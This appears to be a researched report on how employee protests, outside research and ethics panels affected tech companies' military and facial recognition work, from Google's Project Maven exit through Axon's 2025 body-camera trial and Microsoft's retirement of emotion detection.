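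Bloomberg noted that the feature was not very difficult to build and that Google could easily have found other engineers to replace the nine. Their leverage probably came from their standing in the company, because overruling nine influential engineers during a growing revolt would have been damaging. Employees told Bloomberg that the boycott helped set off the larger protests over Maven, which may have been its most important effect.

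The evidence for this account is weaker than that for the letter, because it comes from four current and former employees whom Bloomberg did not name. One said Google had postponed the air gap, while another said the group had reduced the feature's scope. Bloomberg could not establish whether Google had abandoned the air gap or still planned to build it.

The largest contract at stake was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud computing deal worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said on 8 October 2018 that it would not bid. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* quotes the company's two reasons. Google said it "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it didn't have. It added that it would have competed for parts of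 JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed more than one supplier.

The missing certifications are the more convincing reason. Amazon and Microsoft already had them, and Google had little chance of winning the whole contract without them. If Google expected to lose anyway, it gave up little by citing ethics. But Google had just renounced weapons work, and it had good reason to worry about a contract to run the military's computing because it couldn't know what the military would run. Fortune (2018) found it odd that Google withdrew four months after publishing its principles and only four days before bids were due.

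The engineers' refusal to build the air gap could have contributed to Google's withdrawal from JEDI by slowing the certifications. No document or executive has confirmed this, and Google was already behind its rivals when the engineers refused. Fortune (2021) wrote that thousands of employees had successfully lobbied to kill the plan, which gives them too much credit. The staff letter of April 2018 doesn't mention JEDI, and the Pentagon continued the competition without Google. By November 2021 Google was seeking part of JEDI's successor, which the Pentagon planned to split among several suppliers.

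### Why Google gave up Maven

For Maven itself, the first two of the five questions are easy to answer. Google declined to renew the contract, which is a product decision, months after the objections began. The order of events is slightly less clear for the AI Principles. Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that Google had seen the need for principles when it first considered the contract. But Google signed without them, and it announced that it was working on "policies and safeguards" only after employees had found out about Maven.

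Maven is also unusual in that the third question, whether a decision-maker credited the objection, has an answer. Three people at the 1 June meeting described it to Gizmodo, and Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces the key passage. Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. The account is second-hand, but it describes an executive explaining the decision on the day she announced it.

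Google later described its decision in milder terms. Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, said in November 2019 that the company had pressed "the reset button" until it could develop its principles and review processes. He said the decision was about "a discrete contract", according to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019). Walker was speaking at a national security conference and wanted more defence work, so he had good reason not to say that employees had forced the decision.

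The "backlash" that Greene mentioned included press coverage as well as staff anger. Google's executives clearly feared bad press. Li had warned about it before anyone outside Google knew of the deal, and Greene later said she had put off correcting her $9 million figure because the correction would leak and start another "press cycle". The timing is also consistent with press coverage having influenced the decision. In mid-May, when the letter had nearly 4,000 signatures, Gizmodo reported that the pressure seemed to have done little to sway Google. The announcement came about two and a half weeks later, the morning after the leaked emails appeared. The prospect of more leaks may well have hurried the decision, though Google is unlikely to have made all of it overnight.

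Still, the press exposure came mostly from the staff revolt. Reporters learned about Maven from employees, and much of their coverage was about the employees' reaction. Without the protest, the press would probably have had a short-lived story about another technology company working for the Pentagon.

Worries about recruitment are harder to assess. A dozen resignations hardly matter to a company with roughly 80,000 staff, and no published figures show that Maven put off applicants. But AI researchers were scarce in 2018 and could choose among several rich employers, and many of the academics who signed ICRAC's letter taught the students Google hoped to hire. Employees had warned that Maven could hurt recruitment, presumably because they thought this would persuade executives who did not share their ethical views.

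The contract's small size helps explain why the protest succeeded, but it gave Google no reason to leave. Google's parent company took in more than $100 billion a year, so losing $15 million over 18 months would matter little. Executives, however, had wanted Maven for what it might lead to. Black described the deal as "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, and called the faster security certification that came with it "priceless". Companies don't usually give up an opportunity like this because the first contract is small.

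Google very probably left Project Maven because of the staff protest. Microsoft and Amazon had similar commercial reasons to work on Maven but no comparable staff revolt over it. They took on more of the work after Google left, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*.

### Who did the work instead

Google honoured the rest of its contract. In Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* (2019), Shanahan said the company had "got all the way to the end" and delivered products the Pentagon was very pleased with.

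Those products stayed in use. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of Maven, reports that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and that another company then maintained them for the Pentagon. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work. The company was probably Xnor.ai, a Seattle start-up, since GeekWire cites a report that Apple ended Xnor.ai's role in Maven after buying it.

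Google did not completely end its own involvement in Maven either. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Walker wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. The AI Principles allowed reviewers to consider whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom product, so the approval was arguably consistent with them. But the arrangement can't have been what employees wanted when they asked Google to stay out of "the business of war."

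Palantir, a data analysis company with many military customers, began working on Maven in 2018, while Google was still under contract. Its initial job differed from Google's. It was to provide a platform where users could see the drone video, the objects that AI had detected and other data together. Accounts often say that Palantir took over from Google, which is roughly right but omits the overlap and the difference in their initial work. In December 2019, The Next Web (2019) relayed a report that Palantir was also building AI to analyse the video itself. A Palantir contract for Maven worth $91.2 million began in September 2020, according to Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*.

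Palantir's platform became the Maven Smart System. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an American army corps used it to find possible targets and pass their locations to Ukrainian forces, as many as 267 in a day. Every branch of the US military now uses Maven, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it reportedly supported the war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* calls Maven a $13 billion "program of record", meaning it has an established place in the Pentagon's budget. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified, so this figure may not be very reliable.

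This is displacement on a large scale. The protest stopped Google's engineers from building more of Maven after March 2019, and Google gave up whatever it would have earned from later contracts, but Maven still had the algorithms they had already built. Kraus calls Google's exit a major setback for Maven, so it may have slowed the project, though nobody seems to have published an estimate of the delay. Palantir was one beneficiary. Its business with the Pentagon had appeared to be winding down, but a person who worked on Maven told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

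Employees who simply didn't want to work for a military contractor still got most of what they asked for, at least until Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025 and agreed to supply AI for classified military work in 2026.

### Were the protesters wrong?

Shanahan thought the protesters had misunderstood the project. "It is not a weapons project", he said in 2019, since it analysed video from unarmed drones. He accepted that secrecy had caused much of the confusion and blamed Google's reluctance to talk about its role. He also said that some of the engineers on Maven had felt almost ostracised because colleagues criticised them for working with the military.

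Shanahan's description may have been fair for the software of 2018, which worked poorly. The first special forces unit to receive it, in Somalia, found it useless and disconnected it. Even after it improved, more than half of its detections there were wrong. But the employees had objected mainly to what the military could do with the technology later, and later events have supported this concern. By 2020 an army corps was testing Maven for targeting, and General Chris Donahue, who later commanded that corps, has agreed that Maven is a weapons system.

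Critics also complained that a minority had dictated policy. Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said in 2021 that Google's leaders had been "caught flat-footed" by a well-organised group that was smaller than the number of veterans and their family members at the company. Only about one employee in twenty signed, and there is no way to know how many of the others agreed. But the signers had no power to decide policy themselves. They persuaded executives who could have refused, and the elected government promptly hired someone else.

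The most serious charge against the protest is that it led to deaths. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a US drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians. Maven played no part in the strike. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have been alive if the work to apply AI to drone video had not been delayed, and blamed the resistance at Google. Better software might have detected people the operators missed. In an earlier raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

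But the charge holds only if Google's exit delayed Maven enough to keep it out of that operation, the software would have recognised the civilians in time, and the commanders would have called off the strike as a result. The first condition is doubtful, because Google worked on Maven until 2019 and the Pentagon kept using its algorithms afterwards. The other two are guesses. Faster targeting can also lead commanders to order more strikes, so even a much better Maven might not have reduced civilian deaths overall. Kraus concludes that automation's net effect on civilian deaths is unclear, which seems right.

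### Dragonfly

Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China, tested the AI Principles within weeks of their publication. Employees learned of it from news reports in August 2018, and as many as 1,400 signed a letter complaining that the project had gone ahead in secret despite the principles, which showed that "the Principles alone are not enough" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). A later public letter had 407 signatures at Gizmodo's last count. In December 2018 The Intercept reported that Google's privacy team had also confronted the project's leaders, because Dragonfly's engineers had been studying searches from a Chinese website that Google owned without the team's knowledge. The engineers lost access to the data, and work largely stopped. A Google executive told the US Senate in July 2019 that the company had ended the project. As with Maven, there was strong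 outside pressure, including from Vice President Mike Pence, so the outcome cannot be credited to employees alone. But the privacy team's intervention resembled the air gap refusal, because in both cases a small group cut off something the project needed. There was also less displacement than with Maven, because China already had censored search engines and no rival had to build a replacement.

The Dragonfly letter asked Google to be more open about what it was building, but Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said the company became less open. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, Fortune, 2026), she said Google responded to the Maven protest by cracking down on internal communication. She said it closed many of its internal mailing lists, the channel through which employees had first learned about Maven, and shut down its internal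 social network.

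## Facial recognition sales to police, 2018 to 2026

Three weeks after Google told staff it would leave Project Maven, Amazon employees asked their own company to stop selling facial recognition to the police. Amazon continued until June 2020, when it paused sales to police in the same week that IBM left the business and Microsoft promised not to sell to American police departments. George Floyd's murder two weeks earlier probably explains the timing better than anything employees did, although much of the case against the software came from computer scientists who had measured its errors.

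### What each company stopped selling

IBM moved first, on 8 June. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress in a letter that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Digital Trends' *IBM will no longer develop or research facial recognition tech* reported that IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology. This was the broadest of the three decisions, because it applied to every buyer and had no end date. But the words "general purpose" did not rule out systems built for one customer, and Krishna opposed particular uses, such as mass surveillance and racial profiling, rather than the technology as a whole. A person familiar with the decision told CNBC that the business did not bring in significant revenue.

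On 10 June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, a cloud service that analyses images and can search for a face in a customer's database. Amazon still let organisations such as Thorn and Marinus Analytics use Rekognition to find trafficking victims and missing children, according to its statement, which Input reproduces. Courthouse News reported that Amazon did not answer when reporters asked whether the moratorium covered federal law enforcement. The moratorium did take a working product away from some customers, including the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which had been using Rekognition to compare faces from surveillance cameras with old mugshots.

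Microsoft followed on 11 June. Its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell facial recognition to police departments in the United States until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). Microsoft had no such sales to end, according to The Hill's *Microsoft will not sell facial recognition tech to police without federal law*. The pledge left out police in other countries and did not clearly cover federal agencies. Within a week, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell facial recognition to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018.

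### How the error rates became public

The best-known evidence against the technology came from *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then a researcher at Microsoft. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and labelled them by gender and skin tone. They ran the photographs through software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. Earlier test sets had consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so a company could score well overall even if its software did badly on darker-skinned people.

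All three products made errors on fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men and on about 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women, depending on the product. In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
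| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

The companies in the first test had all released better versions of their software. Amazon and Kairos, which had not faced the same publicity, still had error rates closer to those in the first test. Five companies are a small sample, and Microsoft might have improved its software anyway, but few cases have a comparison group even this good. The comparison suggests that publishing the error rates led companies to make their facial analysis more accurate, though they kept selling it.

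Amazon disputed the research, arguing mainly that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face against a database, which is what police do. This is technically right. In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on 189 face-matching algorithms. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, though some of the most accurate showed much smaller gaps. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition for testing. Consumer Reports describes the institute's study as confirming the *Gender Shades* findings, which is a little imprecise because the institute tested matching, not gender classification.

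The ACLU had already run its own test in July 2018, using Rekognition to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, or about 5%. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80%, when police ought to use 99%. Amazon said its own larger test produced no false matches at 99%. But the sheriff's office in Washington County later told Gizmodo that it did not use a threshold, so officers saw the closest candidates however poor the resemblance. Although the ACLU's test was a bad guide to how well Rekognition could perform, it was therefore a reasonable guide to what might happen when a customer ignored the instructions.

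### Two years of objections at Amazon

In May 2018 the ACLU revealed that Amazon was selling Rekognition to police, and began leading a coalition against the sales. In June employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, asking him to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement and to stop providing cloud services to Palantir because of its work for US immigration authorities. An anonymous employee wrote in October that 450 people had signed the letter.

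Far fewer people signed at Amazon than at Google, although Amazon was much larger. Most of its roughly 600,000 staff worked in warehouses, but the 450 who signed were still a small share of its office staff. No reports describe Amazon engineers refusing to work on Rekognition or resigning as a group over it. At a staff meeting in November 2018, Andy Jassy, who ran the cloud division, defended police use of the product. Google's executives had made their first concession to employees within about two months.

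Outside experts had little more success. In spring 2019 dozens of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, publicly defended the audit of Rekognition and called on Amazon to stop selling the software to police. That May, a shareholder proposal to end sales to governments got 2.4% of the vote, and a milder proposal for an independent study of the risks got 27.5%. More shareholder proposals about Rekognition and surveillance failed on 27 May 2020.

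Two weeks later Amazon did much of what the employees had asked. They could fairly say they had been right two years earlier. But that delay makes it hard to argue that their letter caused the decision, especially since Amazon had repeatedly rejected the same request in between.

### Why the companies acted in June 2020

A Minneapolis police officer murdered Floyd on 25 May, and protests spread across the country. On 8 June Democrats in Congress introduced the Justice in Policing Act, which included limits on facial recognition. IBM sent its letter supporting the bill the same day. The letter named Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor and called for "a national dialogue" on whether police should use facial recognition, according to CRN's *Arvind Krishna*.

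Amazon did not explain the timing of its one-year pause on police use (Pisani, *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, 2020). Its statement mentioned neither the protests nor Floyd (The Nation Thailand, *Amazon bans police use of its facial-recognition technology for a year*, 2020). But the company said that Congress had seemed ready "in recent days" to regulate the technology, and that it hoped a year would give lawmakers enough time. Amazon had lobbied for federal rules before, so the pause may have been partly an attempt to look responsible while lawmakers decided how strict to be.

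Imitation also played a part. Once IBM had left, reporters were bound to ask its competitors what they would do. Smith answered the question at a live event, where he pointed to IBM's decision and said that Microsoft had focused on the issue for two years. He had indeed called for regulation in 2018, but Microsoft could have made the same promise at any time in those two years and did not.

None of the three companies publicly credited its engineers, but CNBC's source said that employees were among the many people who had raised concerns with IBM. OneZero reported that more than 250 Microsoft employees had asked the company to drop its police contracts two days before Smith spoke. Smith did not mention them, and his promise, which lost Microsoft no sales, was much less than they wanted.

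IBM came closest to crediting a code, though it was the company's own. Krishna wrote that IBM would not condone uses of technology that conflicted with its "values and Principles of Trust and Transparency". IBM had published those principles in 2018, however, and kept selling facial recognition afterward. The principles may have helped executives justify the exit, but they can't explain why it happened in June 2020.

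The professional code is easier to rule out as a cause of the three companies' pullbacks, at least as far as ACM's public intervention goes, because that came after them. ACM's US policy committee called for a suspension of facial recognition on 30 June 2020, 22 days after IBM's letter and 19 days after Microsoft's announcement. It wanted governments and businesses to stop using the technology wherever it foreseeably threatened people's rights. The committee's chair, James Hendler, said facial recognition was "simply not yet reliably unbiased enough" when lives and liberty were at stake (ACM, 2020). VentureBeat reported that day that all three companies had already acted, members of Congress had introduced a further bill and Boston had banned the technology. The committee's statement might still have influenced lawmakers or smaller vendors.

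Most likely, the protests made police contracts a liability and the research gave companies a respectable reason to drop them. Amazon would probably have kept selling Rekognition to police that summer if there had been no protests. Executives might have answered the protests with donations and statements of support, as most large companies did, without *Gender Shades* and the tests that followed. Buolamwini and Gebru published measurements that critics could cite and companies could check. They had not refused an assignment, signed a petition or leaked anything. Their influence differed from what the professional codes ask of engineers, and it depended on researchers being free to publish unflattering results about large companies, including the one that employed Gebru.

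Accuracy can't have been the only concern, though. Microsoft's software was nearly perfect on the *Gender Shades* photographs by August 2018, yet the company still declined to sell it to police in 2020. Even a flawless system would let police track people across a city, and many of the protesters feared that as much as misidentification.

### What became of the pledges

Congress did not pass the Justice in Policing Act. In May 2021, with its one-year pause almost over and no national rules in place, Amazon extended the pause indefinitely (ACLU of Washington, 2021). Its service terms came to define the pause quite narrowly, barring police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing people. In January 2024, FedScoop found that a government inventory listed an FBI project using Rekognition. The entry described searching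 images for things like weapons and nudity, and it was unclear whether the FBI was also matching faces. The service terms did not clearly prohibit the project, because they referred to "police departments" and covered only face comparison.

IBM's exit had a larger exception. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a biometrics platform. The platform would start with fingerprints, and the plans included face matching for immigration officials and the police. IBM said this was consistent with its letter because the system was not general-purpose and would not support mass surveillance. That position is defensible on the letter's wording, but people who read in 2020 that IBM was leaving facial recognition would not have expected it to build a face-matching system for a government three years later.

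Microsoft's rules became stricter, at least on paper. In 2022 it began requiring customers to apply for access to its facial recognition service, and it did not allow US police departments to use it. In 2024 it banned the use of its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition by or for US police departments. It also banned police anywhere in the world from using the service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras.

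Police could easily buy facial recognition from companies other than IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, and most already did. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a false match. He is thought to be the first person wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The three companies' announcements in June 2020 would not have prevented his arrest even if they had come earlier, because Detroit's software came from DataWorks Plus and used algorithms from Rank One Computing and NEC, a Japanese electronics company.

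Clearview AI, which built its database by copying billions of photographs from the web, said after the pullbacks that it would keep serving police. It has since claimed that more than 3,100 American agencies use its product. Hundreds of police forces use NEC's investigation software, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition*. In June 2026 NEC supplied a live trial in Western Australia, where police scan faces from a marked van. McConvey (2026) reported in *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial* that the state's privacy commissioner had not been consulted.

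This displacement was milder than Maven's because the specialist vendors already had most of the work. In 2020, Smith warned that if every responsible company left the market, less scrupulous ones would serve it, and he asked Congress to act for that reason. His warning is a stronger argument for a law than for staying in the market, since police who wanted fewer restrictions could have chosen another supplier even if responsible companies had stayed.

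### Microsoft's refusal in California

Microsoft had turned down at least one American police customer before the protests. In April 2019, Smith said at Stanford University that a California law enforcement agency had recently asked to put facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. The agency wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that this would lead officers to hold innocent women and members of minorities more often, because the software had learned mostly from pictures of white men. "We said this technology is not your answer," Smith recalled, according to Claims Journal (2019).

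Smith said Microsoft had also rejected a deal with the government of a country that the research group Freedom House does not consider free, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft has turned down California agency and foreign government contracts*. Microsoft had agreed to supply an American prison, where it thought the risks were easier to contain.

Microsoft's reasoning about the California request closely follows the facial recognition principles it published in December 2018, which included fairness and non-discrimination, so these decisions look like the result of a company code. But Smith spoke of human rights in general, and he named neither the agency nor the people inside Microsoft who had objected. There is no record of whether an engineer raised the problem or whether the principles came before the refusal. The only account comes from Smith, Microsoft's president, who was campaigning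 for regulation at the time and had reason to present his company as careful.

Even so, the refusal is better evidence than the June 2020 pledge in one respect, because Microsoft gave up a sale that a customer had actually requested, at a time when there were no nationwide protests about policing. The reason it gave also matches what Gebru, a Microsoft researcher, had helped measure the year before. It isn't known whether the agency found another supplier.

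### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes the Taser, is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States. In 2018 it set up an outside ethics board to advise it on AI products. The 11 members included computer scientists, former police chiefs and civil liberties lawyers. Axon chose the first members and paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each full meeting. The board could not veto anything. Several civil rights advocates declined to join, partly because members had to sign confidentiality agreements.

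The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The board objected only to face matching, which identifies a person by comparing a face with a database. It supported software that merely detects faces so that police can blur them before releasing a video.

The board thought that claims about "accuracy" were close to meaningless without details of the camera, lighting and distance. It preferred to consider false positives (matching the wrong person) separately from false negatives (missing the right one). Suppose, for example, that cameras scan 10,000 passers-by, ten of whom are on a watch list, and the software wrongly matches one in every thousand people who aren't on it. A vendor could call this 99.9% accurate, but police would get about ten false alerts and at most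 ten correct ones. An officer who approaches someone after an alert may expect a dangerous criminal, so a false positive on a street can do more harm than one reviewed at a desk.

Members considered three uses that they thought would be relatively uncontroversial: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licences, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a "most wanted" list. All three raised more difficulties than they expected. Asking a driver for consent, for example, would not help much if the driver felt unable to refuse an armed officer. For the wanted list, they noted that most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences.

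The board advised Axon not to develop face matching products. It said deployment should wait at least until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. Axon agreed in June 2019. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras for the time being, "consistent with the board's recommendation" (*Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment*, 2019).

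This decision is better documented than any of those made in June 2020. The advice came before the decision, the reasons are public, and the person who made the decision credited the advice. Axon's engineers also contributed by answering detailed technical questions, and the board called their assessment of what the cameras could do "sober".

But Axon gave up less than it seemed to. Nobody at the company was working on a face matching product at the time, and California's legislature was already considering a ban on facial recognition in body cameras, as ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon’s Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras* points out. The legislature passed a ban that autumn, which ran from 2020 to the end of 2022. Smith had also told investors in August 2018, when the board had met only once, that the technology was not accurate enough for body cameras,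 according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. The board probably turned Axon's existing reluctance into a public commitment, which made it more embarrassing to change course quietly.

The commitment lasted six and a half years, until Axon began a trial with police in Edmonton, Canada, in December 2025. About 50 officers wore cameras that could match faces. Police loaded one list of 6,341 people they had flagged as violent, armed or otherwise high-risk, and another of 724 people with serious warrants. Officers received no alerts, and trained staff checked possible matches later, so a mistake could not lead directly to a stop (Daily Herald, *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*).

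In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) called the trial "early-stage field research", not a launch. He wrote that the software had become significantly more accurate, that Axon had tuned it to avoid false matches even if that meant missing some people on the list, and that a newer advisory council had offered insights. By then the original board had lost most of its influence. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, and seven colleagues had resigned in 2022 over a plan for a Taser-equipped drone.

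Friedman said Axon should publish the evidence that the technology had improved. Without that evidence, the trial does not seem to have met the board's old conditions. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle "can disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals", so the software did not yet work equally well for everyone. Smith could reply that only a field trial can show how well the software works on a real street, and the trial's design did limit the immediate harm. The board had also wanted open public debate before any police force adopted the technology. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the required assessment on the day Axon and the police announced the trial.

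Axon did not make the face matching software and would not name its supplier. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* identified the supplier in April 2026 as Corsight AI. Police in Essex, England, had temporarily stopped using Corsight's software after an assessment warned of possible bias. In Edmonton, a fault prevented any matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks. The chair of the city's police commission said the force would report on the trial before taking any further steps.

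Motorola Solutions, Axon's main competitor, has so far shown more restraint. It told the Associated Press that it could also add facial recognition to body cameras, but that its ethical principles had led it to hold back from using the feature to identify people proactively. It did not rule out doing so in the future. If Axon starts selling face matching, Motorola's principles may cost it sales to police forces that want the feature.

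The hardware is becoming less of an obstacle. In 2019 the board was somewhat reassured that batteries could not support continuous face scanning through an officer's shift. On 24 October 2026 Axon announced a new camera with 20% more battery life and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. Axon (2026) does not mention facial recognition, but says the extra power is partly for AI features it has yet to develop.

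## Features dropped after ethics review or staff objection

Axon's 2019 advice on facial recognition came from outsiders who published their reasons, but most ethics reviews happen inside companies and leave no public record. The best evidence that these internal reviews stop products comes from a 2021 Reuters investigation, in which Google, Microsoft and IBM described deals and features that their panels had blocked or restricted. Formal advice has had much less influence when a chief executive wanted the product, as with Axon's Taser drone in 2022 and ChatGPT's "adult mode" in 2025 and 2026. Axon and OpenAI eventually stopped for reasons other than an ethics panel's advice.

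### How an ethics review works

A review usually starts when a sales team gets a sensitive request from a customer, or when a product team wants to launch a feature that might cause harm. The team takes the proposal to a panel, which sometimes discusses it for weeks before deciding. Microsoft set up its panel in 2017, and Google and IBM followed in 2018. The table shows who sat on the main panels in 2021, according to the Reuters report, which Claims Journal carried in full.

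| Panel | Members | Example of a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's deal committee ("Lemonaid") | About 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | Rejected an AI lending project |
| Google's Advanced Technology Review Council | More than a dozen top executives and engineers | Held back new services that read emotions |
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel | Specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering | Approved voice mimicry with restrictions |
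| IBM's AI Ethics Board | About 20 department leaders | Refused to adapt facial recognition to spot fevers |

A second Google Cloud committee, "Iced Tea", reviewed the unit's own services. The Advanced Technology Review Council made rulings for the whole company.

Besides approving or rejecting a product, an ethics panel can approve it with conditions, cut some of its features, review it again after it goes on sale, or set a rule for all similar proposals. Google's reviewers have also considered military work, including a Pentagon drone swarm project that the company later left. This kind of review is more flexible than a frontier lab's safety framework, which sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities should trigger which safeguards.

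Executives can overrule an ethics panel, though Reuters reported no case in which they did. They don't need to if they sit on the panel, as they did on Google's top council, or if the panel asks them first. Microsoft's panel consulted Brad Smith, the company's president, before it decided about voice mimicry. An outsider who sees only the final decision can't tell whether the reviewers persuaded the executives or the other way round.

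### What the panels stopped

The lending project is the most impressive of the Reuters cases because Google had a commercial reason to accept it. In September 2020 a financial firm wanted Google Cloud's help using AI to judge whether people were creditworthy. Google thought this could become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. In October the deal committee voted unanimously against the project, reasoning that the system would have to learn from past data and so might repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

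The committee had turned down three similar proposals in the previous year, from customers including a credit card company. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on both of Google Cloud's committees, and her counterpart in sales both wanted a general ruling. The committee therefore decided that Google Cloud would skip all deals related to creditworthiness until the committee could resolve its concerns. Salespeople might welcome such a rule because it saves months of work on a deal that the committee will reject. Under the same policy, Google still aimed to build credit products someday, once research on bias had caught up, but it set no date.

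In 2020 Google's top council also held back new services meant to read emotions from faces, partly because people in different cultures associate different facial cues with the same feeling. Since 2015 Google Cloud had sold a tool that sorted photos of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. Its second committee blocked 13 more emotions that the company had planned to add, including embarrassment and contentment. In 2021 it was considering whether to replace the tool with one that would describe a frown or a smile without interpreting it.

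A review panel at Microsoft changed a voice product but did not stop it. The software could reproduce someone's voice from a short sample, which could help people who had lost their speech but could also let someone fake a politician's words. The panel debated it for more than two years, a long delay for a software company, and Microsoft fully released the product, Custom Neural Voice, in February 2021. Customers had to show that the person whose voice they were copying had consented, and a team that included staff trained in Microsoft's policy had to approve each purchase.

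IBM probably gave up less when it refused a client's request, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, to customise facial recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. The board decided that manual checks would work and be less intrusive, because nobody would keep the photos. IBM left the general-purpose facial recognition business in June 2020 anyway.

The evidence from these cases is strong on the first three of the five questions. Each involved a real product decision, the objection came first, and the people who made the decision gave the objection as their reason. But those people ran the panels and were describing their own work to a reporter. They had little reason to mention a harmful proposal that a panel had approved, and it isn't known how many proposals they approved for each one they refused. The companies also had other reasons to refuse. A lender that discriminates by race can face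 legal action, and by 2021 the European Union was drafting rules for high-risk uses of AI such as credit scoring. The companies also said that acting responsibly was in their financial interest.

Critics told Reuters that companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, said that truly independent and transparent committees might be the best solution but weren't realistic. Bill Foster, a US congressman, said that a company asked to give up profit will reply, "What about our shareholders and our competitors?" He favored regulation that binds every vendor. The lending case supports his argument, because nothing in Google's policy prevented the financial firm from taking its idea to another supplier.

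### Microsoft withdraws emotion detection

In June 2022 Microsoft went further than Google had and announced that it would retire features customers were already using. Its Azure Face service let software developers send in a photo of a face and get back guesses about the person's emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access to these features on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

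Microsoft's reasons were that researchers do not agree on what "emotions" are and that the link between an expression and a feeling doesn't hold reliably across regions, groups of people and situations. It also said the software could help customers stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. These objections concerned more than error rates, and Microsoft withdrew gender classification even though its software had become nearly perfect on the *Gender Shades* photographs.

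Any customer could still use the service to find faces in an image, work out which way a head was turned or check whether someone was wearing glasses. Customers could also still match faces to identities if Microsoft approved their applications. Microsoft kept the retired features for its own accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. That exception is sensible, though it means Microsoft thought the technology had some use.

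Microsoft was unusually direct in crediting its own code for the withdrawal, saying it was bringing its products into line with a new version of its Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for developing and releasing AI. The 27-page document came out of a two-year review (Fortune, 2022). But Microsoft published the Standard and announced the withdrawal on the same day, so it's hard to know whether the Standard led to the decision or the company worked out both together. Activists and academics had already argued for years that nobody should sell such tools, and Microsoft acknowledged some of their criticisms (Hill, 2022, *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'*). Most likely, outside research convinced people within Microsoft, who then used the Standard to get the features removed. If so, this is one of the clearest cases of a company code leading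 to a working feature's withdrawal.

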